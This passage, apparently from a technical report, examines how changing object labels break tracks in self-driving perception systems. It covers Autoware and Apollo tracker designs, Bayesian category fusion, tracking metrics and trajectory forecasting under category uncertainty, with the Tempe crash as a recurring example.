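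The team offers the option because small and large objects need different tests. The boxes around people and bicycles are so small that they may hardly overlap from one frame to the next, so they need a more permissive test than cars do. That test can cause identity switches among large objects. But a shared tracker could apply different tests to different objects, so this is a reason for category-specific settings more than for separate trackers.

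Autoware uses a table of permitted matches instead. The default table in the Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker* has a row and a column for each of eight categories, with a one where a match is permitted and a zero where it isn't. Cars, trucks, buses and trailers can match each other, as can motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, but an unknown object can match only another unknown object. The table is symmetric, so it doesn't matter whether the rows stand for tracks or detections.

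A car relabelled as a truck can therefore keep its track, and so can a pedestrian relabelled as a cyclist, but a car relabelled as a bicycle can't. Every label change in the Tempe log was between vehicle, unknown and bicycle, so this table would have ruled out a match each time. Autoware keeps an unmatched track for one second, and the label switched back and forth several times in about that long, so some of the old tracks might have been matched again.

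Until the old track expires, the object may have two tracks in almost the same place. Autoware has a setting that removes the newer of two overlapping tracks with known labels. This prevents duplicates, but when a "car" turns out to be a bicycle, it removes the track with the correct label.

In Autoware, changing an object's label to "unknown" also affects forecasting. By default, the tracker estimates the velocity of unknown objects but doesn't pass it on to the rest of the software, so the forecasting component would receive the object without a velocity even if the table allowed the match.

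Autoware also has category-specific limits on distance and area, and for these the order of rows and columns matters. In the matching table of a sister package, the Autoware Foundation's *autoware radar object tracker*, rows are tracks and columns are detections. If the limits follow the same order, a detection labelled "car" must cover between 3.6 and 12.1 square metres of ground and be within 2 metres of a vehicle track's predicted position, while one labelled "truck", "bus" or "trailer" can be up to 5 metres away. A bus 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers 30 square metres, so if the detector labels it a car for one frame, that detection would fail the area test against the bus's own track, even though the table of permitted matches allows the pairing.

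### Motion models and noise

A tracker that matches the relabelled detection still needs a motion model for the object. One model in the Autoware Foundation's *Models used in this module* makes sideways velocity decay exponentially, on the assumption that a vehicle that slips sideways soon straightens out. This suits a car but not a pedestrian, who can keep stepping sideways.

Autoware partly avoids this problem by running two motion models in parallel for the same object. It pairs a pedestrian model with a bicycle model, so if a pedestrian gets on a bicycle, the bicycle estimate is already up to date. It does the same for passenger cars and large vehicles, which are hard to tell apart. No default pair covers both a vehicle and a bicycle, so this helps only with changes that the matching table already permits.

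The category can also set the noise values Q and R. Osterburg and colleagues tested this on driving recordings from the public nuScenes dataset, using a constant-velocity model for every category. Their version with the fewest identity switches had 190, compared with 226 for a version that used the same noise values for every category. Three earlier trackers had 235, 275 and 326. IMM-MOT, which had 326, switches between several motion models, but it differs in other ways too, so the comparison is weak evidence against parallel models. Osterburg and colleagues tuned their noise values on the recordings they used for the test.

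When a filter's noise settings depend on the object's category, a changed label alters how quickly new measurements displace the old estimate. Poly-MOT, the tracker with 235 switches, combines high process noise with low measurement noise. Osterburg and colleagues point out that this makes its filter replace the old estimate with the new measurement instead of combining information over time. Its average velocity error was 1.25 m/s, compared with 0.26 m/s for theirs. If a new label brought in settings like these, the track would keep its identifier but lose most of the accumulated information about the object's motion within a few frames.

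Even the better filters gave uncertainty ranges that were too narrow. About 5% of errors should fall outside a consistent filter's 95% range, but 24.6% did for the version with 190 switches. A tracker that uses the filter's uncertainty to set its gates, as Autoware's Mahalanobis test does, can then reject correct matches because the gates are too narrow.

### What a restarted track costs

Suppose a tracker measures an object's position with an error of 0.3 metres, ten times a second, and estimates the velocity by fitting a straight line to the positions. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the velocity after n frames is

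σ ÷ (Δt × √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12)),

where σ is the position error and Δt is the time between frames. A constant-velocity Kalman filter that starts with no idea of the velocity and has no process noise gives the same result.

| Frames since the track started | Standard error of velocity | Position error this causes after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 m/s | 12.7 m |
| 5 | 0.95 m/s | 2.8 m |
| 10 | 0.33 m/s | 1.0 m |
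| 20 | 0.12 m/s | 0.35 m |

Someone walking across the road moves at about 1.4 m/s. After two frames, the tracker has a 37% chance of getting even her direction wrong, if the errors follow a normal distribution. After five frames the chance is 7%, but the standard error is still two thirds of her speed. A track that restarts every five frames never does better than this, however long the sensors detect her. An uninterrupted track would measure her speed to within about a tenth after two seconds.

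Error is especially high in the early frames because it falls faster than the history grows. Doubling the history from 10 to 20 frames cuts the error to almost a third. A new track may also need several measurements before the software treats it as confident. In another version of the documentation, the Autoware Foundation's *autoware multi object tracker*, it needs three, which takes up two of every five frames if the track keeps restarting.

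Some detectors and sensors give a restarted track a rough velocity estimate from its first frame, so less is lost in the restart. The detector that Osterburg and colleagues used estimates velocity by combining several lidar sweeps, and radar directly measures speed toward or away from the sensor. But radar is least informative about sideways movement, which matters most for someone crossing the road.

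### How scores can hide a restart

An identity switch is the obvious sign of a restarted track, but researchers often score each category separately, and then the switch can disappear.

They use several scores. IDF1 pairs each real object with at most one track for the whole video, choosing the pairs that agree in as many frames as possible. The formula is

IDF1 = 2 IDTP ÷ (2 IDTP + IDFP + IDFN),

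where IDTP counts the frames in which an object has its paired track, IDFP counts the remaining tracked detections, and IDFN counts the remaining appearances of real objects. HOTA gives separate scores for detection and association, takes the square root of their product, and averages the result over stricter and looser standards for how well the boxes must fit. For each correct detection, the association score is the number of frames its track and its object share, divided by the number of frames in which either appears.

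*Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (Li, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) introduced TETA, a metric that separates tracking from classification. TETA averages three scores, for localization, association and classification. It groups detections by their position near a real object instead of by their predicted label, so it can give a tracker credit for following an object it has mislabelled.

In this example, a bus is visible for 100 frames. A detector locates it perfectly in every frame, but labels it "bus" in the first 50 and "truck" in the last 50. One tracker keeps the same identifier throughout, and another starts a new track when the label changes. The scores below follow from the definitions.

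| Score | Same identifier | New identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Identity switches, buses only | 0 | 0 |
| IDF1, buses only | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HOTA, buses only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Identity switches, ignoring category | 0 | 1 |
| IDF1, ignoring category | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| HOTA, ignoring category | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| TETA | 0.83 | 0.67 |

If researchers score only the detections labelled "bus", the two trackers get identical results. The last 50 frames count as missed detections for both, and the "truck" detections count as false alarms when trucks are scored. A switch would show up only if the label later returned to "bus" under a different identifier. Scoring by category therefore hides this kind of restart, and a developer who relied on it would have no reason to fix the problem.

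Ignoring the category also has a drawback. Li and colleagues point out that common objects then dominate the score, so a tracker can be terrible with rare ones and still score well. TETA avoids this because it still averages over the objects' true categories.

*FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) measured how long identity errors last in videos of pedestrians, which none of these scores shows directly. ByteTrack, a popular tracker, made 201 identity switches, and the wrong identity lasted 33 frames on average, or at least 1.1 seconds at the videos' frame rates. Half of the errors lasted more than 10 frames.

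Their own tracker, FC-Track, is designed to correct errors soon after they happen. When two people overlap, it stops updating its stored picture of each person. It then compares the next detections with both pictures and moves a detection to the other track if it clearly fits better there. The average error lasted 18 frames, down from 23 for the tracker it builds on, and the median fell from 5 to 3. But the number of switches rose from 236 to 308. Multiplying the counts by the averages gives about 5,650 frames of error for FC-Track and 5,400 for the original, so the total time in error did not fall. IDF1 still rose slightly, from 81.86 to 82.12.

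The tracked objects in these videos are all people, so changes of category played no part. A similar correction might still work for relabelled objects. If a new track appears in the same place as an old track that still exists, and the two look similar, the tracker could merge them.

### Trackers with hundreds of categories

Labels are least reliable in open-vocabulary tracking, where the tracker has to handle categories it never saw in training. The main benchmark is TAO, a collection of videos with 833 categories. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *OVTR* that classifying each frame independently makes the category unstable, so their tracker carries category information from one frame to the next. On unfamiliar categories, it scored 5.4% for classification and 34.5% for association, compared with 1.5% and 33.6% for an earlier tracker, OVTrack. On familiar categories, OVTR's classification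 score was almost four times as high, at 20.1%, but its association score was only slightly higher, at 37.6%.

Low confidence in an object's category can also break a track before matching begins. *COVTrack++* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that choose among 1,203 categories and discard any detection whose classification confidence is too low. Slight blur can push an object below the threshold, so it disappears for a frame even though the detector had found it.

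Their tracker recovers such detections by comparing them with confident detections from the previous frame. If the evidence for a match is strong, the new confidence is 30% of the detection's own confidence plus 70% of the average confidence of its earlier matches. For example, if a detection has a confidence of 0.3 and its earlier matches average 0.8, its confidence rises to 0.65, above the threshold of 0.5. On unfamiliar categories, the full system reached a TETA score of 35.4%, against 31.4% for OVTR, although it also had better video training data.

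The recovery step matches a faint detection only against earlier detections with the same predicted category. Few of the labels are right, but Qian and colleagues observed that a detector tends to give an object the same wrong label in neighbouring frames. Even a wrong label can therefore help with matching if it is consistent. They report that the restriction removes false matches and improves recovery, particularly for unfamiliar categories. When the label does change, the faint detection has no earlier match with the same label and is not recovered.

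### Whether to use the category in matching

The best argument for using the category is that it prevents swaps between neighbouring objects. When a pedestrian walks behind a parked car, her track briefly has no detection of its own, and the nearest one belongs to the car. A tracker that ignores the category might assign the car's detection to her track and then forecast that she will stand still. This could be worse than restarting her track, because the tracker can assign high confidence to the wrong velocity instead of treating it as uncertain.

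Li, Danelljan and colleagues found that requiring identical category labels made their tracker worse at matching objects, while comparing categories by similarity helped slightly. On TAO, the tracker had an association score of 33.5% when it used only appearance and ignored the category. The score fell to 27.4% when it allowed matches only between identical labels, and rose to 35.0% when it compared learned descriptions of the categories, so that a bus and a van counted as similar. On BDD100K, a set of driving videos with eight categories, the corresponding scores were 52.0%, 48.9% and 52.9%.

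Li and colleagues compared their category-free version with QDTrack, which matches only within a label, on driving videos. Association improved from 57.5% to 65.4% for buses and from 39.6% to 48.1% for riders, but only from 46.8% to 47.0% for pedestrians. Buses are easy to confuse with trucks, and riders with pedestrians, so matching only within a label could plausibly break their tracks. Some of the gain may come from detection, which also differed between the two. The softer use of category lowered the association score for trucks from 63.2% to 60.1%.

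Many swaps are also between objects of the same category, where a label can't help. In the videos of dancers and athletes in *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking*, when the track that later took over a person's identity was already active, it was one of the five tracks that overlapped that person most in 99.1% of cases for dancers and 98.2% for athletes.

A strict rule can even cause a swap. If a cyclist is hidden behind a car and the detector labels the car "bicycle", then under Autoware's table the car's own track can't take the detection but the cyclist's track can. Whether the swap happens depends on the distance and area limits.

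A tracker can avoid most of this by treating the label as evidence to weigh against position. Suppose a detector labels real bicycles "bicycle" 80% of the time and real cars "bicycle" 1% of the time. A "bicycle" detection is then 80 times as likely to come from a tracked bicycle as from a tracked car. If position errors are normally distributed, that factor is equivalent to a position error of about three standard deviations, because √(2 ln 80) ≈ 3.0. The label would usually determine which of two close neighbours a detection belongs to. But if only one track is nearby and the detection is exactly where that track should be, a penalty of this size would often not prevent the match, and the object would keep its history.

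## Keeping probabilities over categories instead of one label

An agent that weighs labels as evidence for matching can also use them to track category probabilities, which are its degrees of belief in each possible category given all the evidence so far. It updates these probabilities with each new label, so one odd label shifts its beliefs a little instead of replacing the category.

### Updating on each label

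The agent needs to know how often its classifier makes each kind of mistake. Engineers measure this on objects whose category they know and record it in a confusion matrix. The matrix has a row for each true category and a column for each label, and each entry is the probability of that label for an object of that category. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of category c after the kth label, zₖ:

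P(c | z₁…zₖ) = P(zₖ | c) × P(c | z₁…zₖ₋₁) ÷ D

P(zₖ | c) comes from the confusion matrix, and P(c | z₁…zₖ₋₁) is the probability of category c before the new label. D is the sum of their product over all candidate categories, which makes the new probabilities add up to one.

As an invented example, suppose an object is either a vehicle or a person pushing a bicycle, and both are equally likely at first. A vehicle is labeled "vehicle" with probability 0.8, "other" with probability 0.1 and "bicycle" with probability 0.1. For a person pushing a bicycle, those probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each "vehicle" label therefore halves the odds that the object is a person, and each "other" or "bicycle" label triples them.

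| New label | Odds of person to vehicle | Probability of person |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| Vehicle | 1 : 2 | 0.33 |
| Other | 3 : 2 | 0.60 |
| Vehicle | 3 : 4 | 0.43 |
| Bicycle | 9 : 4 | 0.69 |

A rule that keeps only the last label would end with "bicycle", and a majority vote would give "vehicle". Neither rule could give the right answer, because the classifier has no label for a person pushing a bicycle. Bayes' rule can, because such a person tends to produce a mixture of labels, and the rule counts that mixture as evidence. Five more pairs of "vehicle" and "bicycle" would raise the probability that the object is a person pushing a bicycle to 0.94.

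Keeping probabilities works only if the true category is among the candidates. If the agent considers only vehicles and cyclists, the same four labels make it 89% sure that the person is a vehicle. This assumes that cyclists are labeled "bicycle" 80% of the time and given each of the other labels 10% of the time. Uber's software had a category for pedestrians, but a confusion matrix measured on ordinary pedestrians would be little help in predicting the labels for someone pushing a bicycle.

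Bayes' rule can also combine classifiers with different strengths. MathWorks' *Introduction to Class Fusion and Classification-Aided Tracking* simulates a crosswalk with seven road users and two detectors. One detector is right 90% of the time about cars and trucks but only 30% of the time about bicycles and pedestrians, and the other has the opposite strengths. With the first detector alone, the tracker misclassifies both bicycles. With both detectors, it classifies all seven objects correctly and gives each answer a probability of 100%.

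Many classifiers output a probability for every category instead of a single label, and an agent can multiply these probabilities along an object's track. In *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference*, the classifier alone identified 45.2% of animals correctly on one dataset. A majority vote along each track raised this to 48.8%, and multiplying the probabilities raised it to 51.4% with the same tracker. On the hardest dataset, the figures were 22.3%, 23.2% and 23.5%.

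A classifier's output already reflects how common each category was in its training data, so an agent that multiplies ten outputs together counts those frequencies ten times. Unless it divides out the extra factors, the result is biased, most strongly against rare categories.

### Objects that really change kind

The calculation so far assumes that an object's category never changes, so the order of the labels makes no difference. Suppose a classifier labels someone "pedestrian" for 20 frames, and then she gets on a bicycle. If a correct label is eight times as likely as a wrong one, the agent needs 20 "cyclist" labels to return to even odds, which takes two seconds at ten frames a second.

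The usual remedy is a transition matrix T, where T(c′, c) is the probability that an object of category c′ will belong to category c in the next frame. Before each new label, the agent computes

P(c in frame k) = Σ T(c′, c) × P(c′ in frame k−1),

where the sum runs over every category c′. It then applies Bayes' rule as before. The combination is a hidden Markov model, in which the true category can change from frame to frame but the agent observes only the labels. If the chance of switching between pedestrian and cyclist is 0.1% per frame, the agent in this example is 84% sure of "cyclist" after four labels, or 0.4 seconds. The drawback is that four wrong labels in a row would have the same effect.

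Much of the research on tracking assumes that an object can't change kind, and treats an apparent change as a new object. Radecki, Campbell and Matzen (2016), in *All Weather Perception*, point out that when people get out of a car, the car is still a car and the people are new objects. Qin (2018), in *Joint Target Detection, Tracking and Classification with Forward-Backward PHD Smoothing*, gives the example of an aircraft launching a missile. In both cases it is correct to set the probability of a change of kind to zero in the transition matrix. But if a pedestrian gets on a bicycle, a model that gives that change zero probability would have to treat her new behaviour as a long run of errors.

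Radecki and colleagues warn that a category's probability can also become zero by accident, when a few bad measurements make it so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and that no later evidence can then raise it. Their software kept every probability slightly above zero and slightly below one.

### Apollo's type fusion

Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths the categories of a whole track at once. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, which describes this method, is undated. It probably dates from around the start of 2018, because it covers only lidar and radar, and Apollo 2.5, released later that year, introduced a set of sensors that combined radar with a camera.

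The method uses a linear-chain conditional random field, which gives a score to every possible sequence of categories for a track. In general form, the score is

Σ log uₜ(cₜ) + Σ log T(cₜ₋₁, cₜ).

The term uₜ(cₜ) measures how well category cₜ fits the classifier's output in frame t. Apollo corrects that output with a learned confusion matrix. T is again a matrix of transition probabilities, which Apollo learned from many recorded tracks.

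With Apollo's four categories, a track of 20 frames has about a trillion possible category sequences. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without scoring them all. For each category, it keeps only the best sequence that ends in that category. In the next frame, it extends each of the four sequences to each of the four categories and again keeps the best one for each final category.

For example, suppose the probability of keeping the same category is 0.99 and there are two candidates, vehicle and bicyclist. After a long run of frames that favour "vehicle", the classifier begins to favour "bicyclist" by 0.7 to 0.3. Switching category is 99 times less likely than staying, and each new frame favours the switch by a factor of only 2.3, so the best sequence changes after six such frames. The algorithm then relabels the previous five frames as well, so an agent that stores the result corrects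 its record of the past along with its current belief.

The result is a single best sequence, which doesn't show how close the alternatives were. A component that forecasts the object's path would have less information than if it received the probabilities. Apollo's description includes no measurements of how well the method works.

The method also needs an unbroken track to smooth. Apollo's listed features for matching lidar detections to tracks include position, direction, size and number of lidar points, but not category. Repeated changes in an object's category should therefore not break the track used to correct them.

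### Motion as evidence about category

An object's movement is also evidence of what it is. In joint tracking and classification, the agent runs a separate Kalman filter for each category and compares how well they predict the next measurement. For a position in two dimensions, the likelihood of the measurement under category c is

L(c) = exp(−d² ÷ 2) ÷ (2π√|S|),

where d is the Mahalanobis distance between the measurement and that filter's prediction, and |S| is the determinant of the expected error's covariance matrix. L(c) enters Bayes' rule in the same way as the probability of a label. The category probabilities in turn determine how much the agent relies on each filter.

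The denominator penalizes vague predictions. Suppose a vehicle filter and a pedestrian filter both predict an object's sideways movement over one second with a mean of zero, but with standard deviations of 0.2 metres and 1 metre respectively. A sideways movement of 0.8 metres is then about 430 times as likely under the pedestrian filter, while no sideways movement is five times as likely under the vehicle filter.

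The pedestrian in Tempe moved across the road at about 1.8 metres per second without travelling along it, which a car facing along the road can't do. Her past positions could therefore have helped the software identify her as well as predict her path.

Radecki and colleagues tested classification by motion alone. They recorded a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car and a bus with a handheld GPS unit that had a typical error of 1.1 metres, and removed stretches with almost no movement. They used some of the data to set each filter's noise, then drew 100 sections of 50 consecutive measurements, one second apart, from each recording. The best-fitting filter matched the true category for 100% of pedestrian sections, 99% each of car and bus sections, and 50% of cyclist sections. The cyclist stopped and started more often, and the most common error on cyclist sections was classifying them as pedestrian.

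These are good results for such crude data, but each decision used about 50 seconds of movement. Software that has been watching someone for five seconds would have much less data, although its sensors would be more precise. The test also used only one car and one bus route, so it is weak evidence about unusual drivers.

An agent that classifies an object by its motion can also be wrong until the object does something distinctive. *Multi-sensor joint target detection, tracking and classification via Bernoulli filter* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) simulated a target that flew straight for 20 seconds and then turned. The target belonged to a class that could turn, but the filter quickly assigned it to one that always flew straight. This was reasonable, because each second of straight flight was less likely for a target that could turn. The filter corrected the classification when the turn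 began.

In one version of their system, each sensor shared its estimates with its neighbours instead of sending its measurements to a central computer. In this version, the correction also made other beliefs less accurate. The estimated probability that the target existed fell for several seconds, and the tracking error rose. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the change of class, although the target's true class never changed.

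Osterburg and colleagues found that standard filters are overconfident, so an agent that uses them would give too much weight to small differences in movement.

### When the classifier repeats its mistakes

Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if the classifier's errors are independent from frame to frame, given the true category. They usually aren't, because neighbouring frames show the object from nearly the same distance and angle, in the same light. In the worked example, five "bicycle" labels from nearly identical views would multiply the odds of a person by 243, when together they may justify little more than the factor of three for a single label.

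*On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (2023) examined overconfidence in maps that robots build by combining category predictions from many images. The combined map was severely overconfident, even though the confidence of the single-image predictions was only slightly off. The paper attributes this partly to the false assumption that predictions from different images are independent, and partly to errors in the map's geometry. Overconfidence in the single-image predictions contributed little.

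A calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. In *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), a filter uses the detector's confidence in each frame to estimate whether a tracked object exists. Calibration gives the filter better inputs, but its estimates will still be too certain if it treats similar frames as independent.

A more direct remedy is to skip views that add little. Li and Guivant (2020, *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking*) combined classifications of an object only when the number of lidar points on it had changed enough since the last view they used. They tested this on driving recordings from the public KITTI dataset, using a classifier they had deliberately undertrained. With perfect tracking, average precision rose from 54.4% to 79.3% for pedestrians and from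 92.2% to 97.4% for cars. These gains come partly from combining views at all and partly from choosing them carefully.

With a real tracker, the score for pedestrians rose only from 57.5% to 73.0%. The average track lasted 5 to 10 frames, depending on the recording, compared with 27 to 62 under perfect tracking. Broken tracks leave fewer views to combine, which makes categories less reliable, and unreliable categories can in turn break tracks.

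Skipping similar views means fewer updates, and the best threshold for skipping them differed between pedestrians and cyclists. Li and Guivant's system also stopped classifying an object once it was confident enough. This saves computing time, but a confident mistake then goes uncorrected for as long as the object is tracked, and a pedestrian who gets on a bicycle would still be classified as a pedestrian.

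A single extreme output can do as much harm as many repeated ones. *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping* (2023) gives a numerical example in which one overconfident wrong measurement overturns the combined probabilities, however many measurements came before it. The paper's method moderates each measurement before combining it and accounts for how uncertain the classifier's model is. An agent that does this will also respond more slowly to a surprising but correct observation.

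### How quickly to correct a category

Suppressing false changes of category usually delays real ones. Suppose an agent changes category only after three identical labels in a row. If the classifier gives a particular wrong label 20% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.8%. But at ten frames a second, waiting for two more labels takes 0.2 seconds, and a car at 44 mph travels about four metres in that time. If the errors are correlated, wrong labels come in longer runs, so the same delay prevents fewer false changes.

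Carnegie Mellon University's team used a rule of this kind in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless cars. Darms, Rybski and Urmson describe the team's software in *Classification and Tracking of Dynamic Objects with Multiple Sensors for Autonomous Driving*. The software could represent an object as a box or a point, and it evaluated a change between the two only after a sensor had proposed it for several cycles in a row.

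The software also recorded whether it had observed each object moving, separately from whether the object was moving now. Once an object had moved for long enough, the software kept this record for a fixed period, so it could distinguish a parked car from one that had just stopped. A wrong record could last just as long. Darms and colleagues describe their settings as a compromise between delay, sensitivity to slow objects and false alarms. With a similar record, Uber's software might not have treated the pedestrian in Tempe as static.

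The traffic-sign reader in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) goes further by locking a sign's label after enough consistent evidence, then ignoring contrary results from single frames. It also ignores "unknown" results when a known label is locked. A known label can replace a locked "unknown" on weaker evidence because, according to the paper, suppressing "unknown" is less dangerous than suppressing a real change of class.

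This makes sense for signs, which rarely change kind as a car approaches. It would be riskier to apply to road users. In Tempe, the pedestrian's label alternated between "vehicle" and "other" for the first three seconds. A rule that ignored "other" would probably have wrongly locked her label as "vehicle", and would have discarded the evidence that she was something else.

Another option is to give old evidence less weight over time. *Extended target tracking utilizing machine-learning software* (2023), a paper on tracking animals, gives each new classification a weight K between 0 and 1, so that 1 − K acts as a forgetting factor. If the agent takes a weighted average with K = 0.2, a category that starts at zero passes 50% after four frames in which the classifier is certain of it. Repeated outputs can't make the average more certain than the outputs are. This avoids false certainty, but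 it also prevents many weak independent clues from adding up to a strong conclusion.

The same paper suggests deleting a track if its highest category probability falls below a threshold. This removes false detections, but it could also erase a real object's history when the classifier splits the probability among several categories.

An agent can also use later observations to improve earlier estimates. In Qin's simulations, this reduced error by up to 40% on a measure that combines errors in the number and positions of objects. However, the improved estimates are of past moments, and a car has to decide when to brake using its estimate of the present.

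Revising more of the past also takes more computing time. Wei, Zhang and Yi (2021), in *Multi-target Joint Tracking and Classification Using the Trajectory PHD Filter*, simulated planes and drones that differed in how sharply they could turn. One run took 8.7 seconds when the filter revised only the latest time step and 28.1 seconds when it revised the last 30. Each increase in the number of steps revised improved accuracy by less than the one before.

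Flicker also affects systems that don't track separate objects. Occupancy networks, for example, use camera images to predict what fills each small block of space around a car. In *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) add a component that corrects the current prediction with information from earlier frames, and propose a score for consistency over time. They report better performance with negligible extra computation.

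### Objects that fit none of the categories

Category probabilities always add up to one, so an object that fits nothing on the list still gets a confident-looking answer. The remedy is to add an "unknown" category under which no label is strongly expected. For the agent that considered only vehicles and cyclists, suppose an "unknown" object yields each of the three labels a third of the time. If "unknown" starts at 10% and the others at 45% each, the sequence "vehicle, other, vehicle, bicycle" raises "unknown" to 28%. If the sequence repeats twice more, "unknown" reaches 61%, although a vehicle was the most probable category early on.

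The result depends on the starting probability, which is hard to set because engineers can't measure how often an agent will meet things they haven't thought of. An agent that is quick to answer "unknown" also loses useful information about ordinary objects. In sunny trials with one car and two pedestrians, Radecki and colleagues' full system almost never confused a pedestrian with a car, but it left the tracked object unclassified about an eighth of the time.

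An "unknown" category also needs a motion model that allows for movement in any direction. Uber's software had no such model, so a more accurate probability that the pedestrian was "other" could have made its forecast worse.

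## How the category shapes the forecast, and what lost history costs

Category probabilities help a driving system only if its forecasts use them. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* that most forecasting models receive only an object's most likely category and its estimated motion, and treat both as certain. A mistake in either input can make the forecast wrong.

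### What each input contributes

A forecasting model uses an object's category to estimate traits common to that kind of object, such as likely goals, usual speeds and whether they keep to lanes, and uses past motion to estimate what this particular object is doing.

Some models use different motion equations for different categories. In Trajectron++, which Ivanovic and colleagues used as their starting point, a pedestrian can immediately move in any direction, but a vehicle has to turn first. Suppose the software labels a person walking across the road as a vehicle facing along the lane. The forecast then can't show her moving straight sideways, although at 1.4 m/s she will be 4.2 metres to the side after three seconds. When the software labels a car as a pedestrian, Trajectron++'s forecast spreads out sharply, which can abruptly change the self-driving car's planned route around that car.

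An object's category can even override its measured speed in a forecast. In one recorded scene, Ivanovic and colleagues changed the input to their forecasting model so that every road user was labeled a pedestrian with full certainty, and left the past motion unchanged. The model then forecast normal walking speeds for all of them, including two cars driving straight ahead. Something similar may have happened in Tempe, where the software predicted that a "bicycle" would follow the lane despite a second of sideways movement.

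Without a category, a model can still extend an object's recent motion. This works for short forecasts but gets worse over longer ones, because it ignores the road layout and other traffic. If the model has the category but no past motion, it can only use typical behaviour, and a typical pedestrian could be waiting at the kerb or crossing in either direction.

### Averaging over categories or picking one

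An agent that is unsure of an object's category can make a forecast for each candidate and weight it by that category's probability:

p(future | history) = Σ p(c | history) × p(future | c, history),

where the sum runs over every category c. The history appears twice because past motion is evidence about the category and also about what an object of that category will do next.

Here is an invented example:

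| Category | Probability | Forecast | Enters the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.5 | Stays where it is | No |
| Vehicle | 0.3 | Keeps to its own lane | No |
| Pedestrian | 0.2 | Crosses the road | Yes |

If the car uses only the most likely category, it predicts that the object will stay put and has no reason to slow down. Averaging the forecasts across categories gives a 20% chance of a collision. If a collision is 100 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, the car should slow down for any chance above 1%.

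The average depends on the quality of the forecasts that go into it. Forecasting that an unknown object will stay put is unreasonable if it has been moving sideways for two seconds. Extending its motion instead would put the unknown object in the car's path too, raising the chance of a conflict to 70% even before the sideways movement changed the category probabilities.

The agent also averages over whole futures rather than positions. If an object will either stay at the kerb or cross to the far side, averaging the two positions would place it in the middle of the road, which matches neither forecast.

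### Whether people average

This sum is part of the rational model, which the psychologist John Anderson published in 1991 to describe how people use categories to predict things they haven't observed. The Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari* gives the example of a car that could be a Ferrari or a Lotus. Ferraris are mostly red, and British racing cars like the Lotus were traditionally green. Under the rational model, someone unsure which car it is should expect some chance of red and some of green, but no chance of a yellow mixture.

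In 1994, Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross reported that people mostly don't reason this way. Participants studied geometric drawings supposedly made by different children, then predicted an unseen feature of a new drawing. For example, they might predict the colour of a square that either Peter or Chris could have drawn, when Peter had drawn more squares than Chris. The experimenters changed the features of the less likely child's drawings to see whether the predictions changed.

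Suppose there is a 65% chance that Peter drew the square and a 35% chance that Chris did. If none of Chris's drawings are green in one version and all of them are green in another, someone who averages over both possibilities should put the chance of green 35 percentage points higher in the second version. But *Reasoning with uncertain categories* (Murphy, Chen and Ross, 2012) reports that changing the less likely category did not influence people's predictions. Later experiments confirmed that changing the most likely category did influence them.

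In Ross and Murphy's *Category-based predictions*, people read stories in which an object had two possible identities, and based their predictions on only one even when the story emphasized the uncertainty. However, the early studies relied on null results, which are weak evidence. In *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, Murphy and Ross introduced a way to classify individual answers and found that people did combine categories under some conditions. In five experiments in 2012, Murphy and colleagues found that most people relied on the most likely category, but a minority consistently averaged across categories. Other researchers have found little evidence of either strategy, and think people may rely on which features tend to occur together.

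People also handle uncertainty better when they can see the probabilities. In one story, a stranger entering a house was probably an estate agent but possibly a burglar, and readers tended to ignore the possibility of a burglar. When experimenters asked readers for the two probabilities and displayed their answers on a screen, they took the uncertainty into account.

### Testing the average on driving data

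Categories change often enough to matter for forecasting. Ivanovic and colleagues found that the most likely category changed at least once for 2.1% of the road users in a large set of Lyft driving recordings. Most of these changes were to or from "unknown". A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3% of them, so most were not momentary.

The Lyft software was almost always certain of its category, even when it was about to change it, so averaging would have made little difference. Ivanovic and colleagues therefore assembled PUP, a set of 1,637 ten-second recordings from Tokyo with less certain and unsmoothed category probabilities. They compared three ways of using the category:

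| Use of the category | Average error over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| The model receives only the likeliest category | 0.69 m |
| The model receives all the probabilities | 0.65 m |
| The model makes separate forecasts and weights them by probability | 0.84 m |

The weighted version, which follows the formula most closely, did worst of the three on this error measure, which is based only on the most likely path. The measure gives no credit for noticing a less likely danger, but the weighted version also did worst on a score based on the whole forecast.

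Ivanovic and colleagues blame training the separate forecasts together on the same recorded paths, which partly taught each one to imitate the others. The weights may also have contributed, since they came from the classifier's current output and left out the evidence from past motion. The formula is still correct as a matter of probability, but a model can lose the benefit if it learns poor forecasts for the individual categories. Giving the model all the probabilities as an input was safer here.

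### What a short history costs

Most of the measured harm from a short history comes from giving it to a model trained on long ones. Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Recover to Predict*, tested this on Argoverse 2, a set of 250,000 driving scenarios in which models usually get five seconds of motion and forecast the next six. Each model makes six forecasts, and only the best one counts.

With the full five seconds of history, a forecasting model called DeMo had an average error of 0.658 metres. With only the last second, its error rose by 31%, to 0.861 metres. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a version of DeMo on one-second histories, its error was 0.675 metres, less than 3% above the original figure. On Argoverse 1, where the usual history is two seconds, cutting it to half a second raised the error from 0.606 to 0.781 metres, or to 0.669 metres when the model was trained on half-second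 histories.

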